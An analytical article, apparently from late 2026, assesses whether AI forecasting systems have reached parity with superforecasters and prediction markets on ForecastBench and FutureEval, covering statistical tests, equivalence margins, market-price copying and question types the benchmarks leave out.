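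The choice of scale alone can change the projected date when AI matches superforecasters. If a model's Brier score improved from 0.119 to 0.103 in a year, which is ForecastBench's estimated rate of progress, the model would need another 12.8 months at that rate to close the remaining gap of 0.017. On the index, the same model rose 2.4 points, from 65.5 to 67.9, and is 2.7 points short of the superforecasters, so it would need 13.5 months. The index gives a later date because steady progress in the Brier score produces accelerating gains on the index, which a straight-line projection ignores.

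The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July 2026, eight months before the earlier projected date and ten before the later one. July 2026 lies inside both intervals, so the projections were not statistically wrong, but intervals of about two years could hardly have been much use for planning. The intervals also covered only the uncertainty in fitting a line and left out the possibility that progress would not follow one.

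The projections and the announcement also refer to slightly different events. The projections were for the date when the best model's trend would reach the superforecasters' score. The announcement required only that a statistical test find no significant difference between a system and the superforecasters, which can happen while the system is still behind.

### The parity announcement

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that several AI systems had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters on ForecastBench. It was replying to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post published two weeks earlier, on July 2, in which Scott Alexander argued that AI systems had begun to beat the best human forecasters. The best of the systems on ForecastBench came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for and filters recent information, and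 collects forecasts from several models. Another LLM then reviews the reasoning and produces the final forecast.

The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. Cassi's one-sided p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the superforecasters' favour 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. These correspond to scores about one standard error worse than the superforecasters', which suggests but does not establish that the superforecasters were more accurate than these systems.

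AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 submissions ranked above them on the preliminary board, which covers only those questions. The institute expects these early rankings to hold up, but Good Judgment points out that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the same board in March, and three of them had fallen below by mid-April as more questions resolved.

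The institute cautioned that its human forecasts date from 2024, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that many confidence intervals overlap so much that the data fit parity between AI and humans better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the announcement, was much more critical. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objections deserve separate answers.

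Its main objection is that the comparison uses a single human sample from July 2024. The superforecasters and the current AI systems have no questions in common, so comparing them depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. The scale may have moved since July 2024, and superforecasters working today with AI tools might do better. The age of the human scores does not by itself make them unfair, since the superforecasters answered questions from July 2024 with the news available at the time.

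Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and barely updated their forecasts, although research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals. ForecastBench assigned three superforecasters to each question, and about eight answered in practice. Good Judgment says even its smallest client projects use at least 16, who can discuss the question and revise their answers. The objection is sound, but AI may still have matched the median of a few people who each answered once, which is a lower standard than the best a team of superforecasters can do.

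The third complaint is that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The complaint is stronger for the July question, because temperature records give a forecaster most of what they need. Although a database can resolve the Messi question, a forecaster can't use it to find out who will be injured.

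By early December, no results had appeared from the new superforecaster round that the institute had planned for the autumn. If the superforecasters answer a normal ForecastBench round, AI systems will get the same questions on the same date, which removes the first objection. Good Judgment fears that the new round will repeat the old design, in which case the objection about teamwork will remain.

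### Bots and Pros on the same questions

Most of these objections don't apply to FutureEval, because the Pros forecast every season, as a team and on the same questions as the bots. When Good Judgment wrote in July, it could cite Metaculus's finding that the Pros had won every comparison "by a large margin". Metaculus didn't publish the much closer results for spring and summer 2026 until September and December.

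The bots that nearly tied with the Pros were a team of ten whose forecasts Metaculus combined. Metaculus chose them by their results on questions the Pros did not answer, so the choice did not give the bots an unfair advantage. But the result does not apply to a typical AI system. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros in summer 2026, and the best single bot scored −4.51 in spring. Individual Pros are also still hard to beat. When Wilson ranked people and bots together on the summer questions, Pros took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

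Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to the public. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, on August 20, 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Cup, but likens these results to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof that AI is as good as human forecasters.

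One reason for caution is that many people enter the Cup and then answer few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, gives the example of a Metaculus bot that came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup. That put it in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

### Why no significant difference is not equality

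The summer result against the Pros has a p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the teams were equal, a gap of 0.26 points or more in either direction would occur about 94% of the time. This isn't strong evidence that the teams are equal, because a tournament with only five questions would usually show no significant difference even if the teams were unequal.

The summer confidence interval, roughly −6.5 to 6, is wider than the spring interval, −4.87 to 2.37, because scores varied more from question to question in the summer. The spring result is therefore better evidence that the bots and the Pros are close, even though its gap was larger. Weighting the two seasons by their precision gives a combined score of about −1, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. A score of −4.1 would mean that where the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, the bots gave it 67%.

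To show that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes, the organisers need an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, they choose a margin, which is the largest gap they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the bots are worse by the margin or more, and the other to rule out that the bots are better by that much. If both succeed at the 5% level, the organisers can call the teams equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin.

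With a margin of 5 points, the spring result would pass because its 90% interval runs from −4.3 to 1.8. The summer result would fail because its interval runs from about −5.6 to 5.0. With a margin of 2 points, both would fail. Metaculus did not set a margin in advance, so these figures only illustrate the method. With as much variation as in spring, a test with a 2-point margin would need about 700 questions, or seven seasons' worth.

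ForecastBench's comparison is also imprecise. On market questions in August 2026, Cassi's best entry beat the market's Brier score by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173. Dominus gives an interval for each. If we combine these and treat the errors as independent, because Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a superforecaster lead of 0.020 to a Cassi lead of 0.029. At an improvement rate of 0.016 a year, the best AI system could be more than a year behind the superforecasters or almost two years ahead, so an equivalence test with any useful margin would fail.

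The evidence suggests that the best AI systems are roughly as accurate as expert humans on short-range public questions. FutureEval provides the stronger evidence because its comparison does not depend on a chain of models or an old human sample. Neither benchmark shows that AI and experts are exactly equal, or that AI is ahead.

### Copying the market price

A system can score fairly well on ForecastBench's market questions by repeating the market price in its prompt. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. The correlation alone would not prove copying, because many markets are close to 0% or 100% and any competent forecaster would agree with them, but the exact matches are harder to explain otherwise.

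ForecastBench's own models score about 16 index points higher when they are shown the market price, reaching a median index of 68.1. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the shown price unchanged would have scored 70.9 in August 2026, so on average these models lowered their scores by departing from it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the 70.9 "copier line".

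In 2024, the superforecasters were also shown the market price in all 90 of their market questions, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." They finished 4.7 points above the score for copying the price, and Cassi's best entry finished 5.7 points above it. Copying the price can't explain Cassi's result, though Good Judgment is right that the July announcement did not discuss the problem.

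Copying market prices could still make a system appear to match the superforecasters on the overall score. Market questions count for half of that score, so a system that copied every price it was shown would tie with the superforecasters if it beat them by about 4.7 points on dataset questions, even though it added nothing to the market's judgement.

Dominus also compared the market with all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. To measure the role of luck, Dominus drew 2,000 random resamples of each entry's questions and recalculated its score on each. Across 527 tests, a few entries would seem to beat the market by luck alone, so Dominus applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of significant results. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

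The tests found no entry better than the market, but they could have missed one that was. If only one entry had beaten the market, it would have needed a p-value below 0.0001 to pass, and the smallest that 2,000 resamples could produce was 0.0005. At least six entries would have had to reach that minimum for any of them to pass. The tests also used the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompts. An entry could therefore improve on the price it was given and still fail to beat the market, and some of the 442 may have done no worse than the price they were given.

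The two that came closest were Cassi's entry (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters. But the institute singled out Cassi because it led the leaderboard, largely on the same questions, so selecting the best of many entries still biases its p-value downward.

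*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, also reports that leading models added almost no information to the market price over 25 ForecastBench rounds, while the superforecasters added far more in their one round. The preprint is weaker evidence about specialised systems because its title refers to general models and it dates from June 13, before Cassi's entry passed the superforecasters.

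Some developers report beating markets. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months. If prices are fair, the chance of multiplying a stake by k is at most 1/k. Here that is about 1 in 57,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation for any one trader. But traders can pick the few markets where the price looks wrong, whereas ForecastBench scores a system on every question, so an AI could make money on selected bets without being more accurate than the market on average.

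The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions in a backtest starting in November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, and it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one forecast, by its own explanation. The superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% probability, while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut came. If the market's probability was 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was only 0.0064 better than the market's. Had there been no cut, their score would have been 0.154 worse, a loss 24 times as large as the gain.

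Shared questions also help in comparing people with markets. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races from the day before the election. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, which was still undecided. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. No AI system took part. In Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a chance 9 to 11 percentage points higher than Polymarket did, and all three Democrats won. Much of the lead may therefore come from one correct judgement about the Democrats' prospects that year, so the 16 races are weaker evidence than 16 unrelated questions would be.

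### Questions that the tests leave out

In November 2026, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that the next task is to learn how its performance declines on other kinds of questions. Alexander's list of gaps draws on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute.

One gap is conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Policymakers need such forecasts to compare their options. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully grasp the idea. The experts who spoke to Alexander expected AI to improve gradually at these questions. They would not guess whether it was now better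 or worse at them than the average smart person, but thought it was still behind top superforecasters. They expected results from a new benchmark within a few months.

Testing forecasters on conditional questions also takes many questions, because a question is scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance of coming true, about four out of five questions will never be scored.

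Even a good conditional forecast may not tell a policymaker what effect a decision would have. A weak economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. A forecaster would then be right to give a bad economy a higher probability if the Democrats win, even though the win would not have caused it. In the real world, nobody can observe what would have happened if the other party had won. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay from that point many times to measure its effect.

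Long-range questions are missing from current scores because they have not resolved yet. ForecastBench includes forecasts up to ten years ahead, but the first were made in 2024, so the ten-year forecasts can't be scored until 2034. The questions that have resolved so far are mostly short-range, and FutureEval's tournament questions are designed to resolve within months. Current scores would therefore hardly show whether people are better or worse than AI at judging slow political change.

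Every forecaster in these benchmarks also receives finished questions, so neither benchmark measures skill at choosing what to ask. Good Judgment's clients often need help with that choice. In Good Judgment's trial runs, AI wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or had ambiguous resolution criteria. FutureSearch's automated system has shown that AI can write usable questions if other agents reject most of the drafts, but choosing a question that matters to a particular decision is a different skill.

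Finally, some subjects may be hard for both people and AI. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. A single miss like this proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. Repeated errors in the same direction are more worrying, and comparing AI with people can't reveal them, because forecasters who make the same mistake get the same score.
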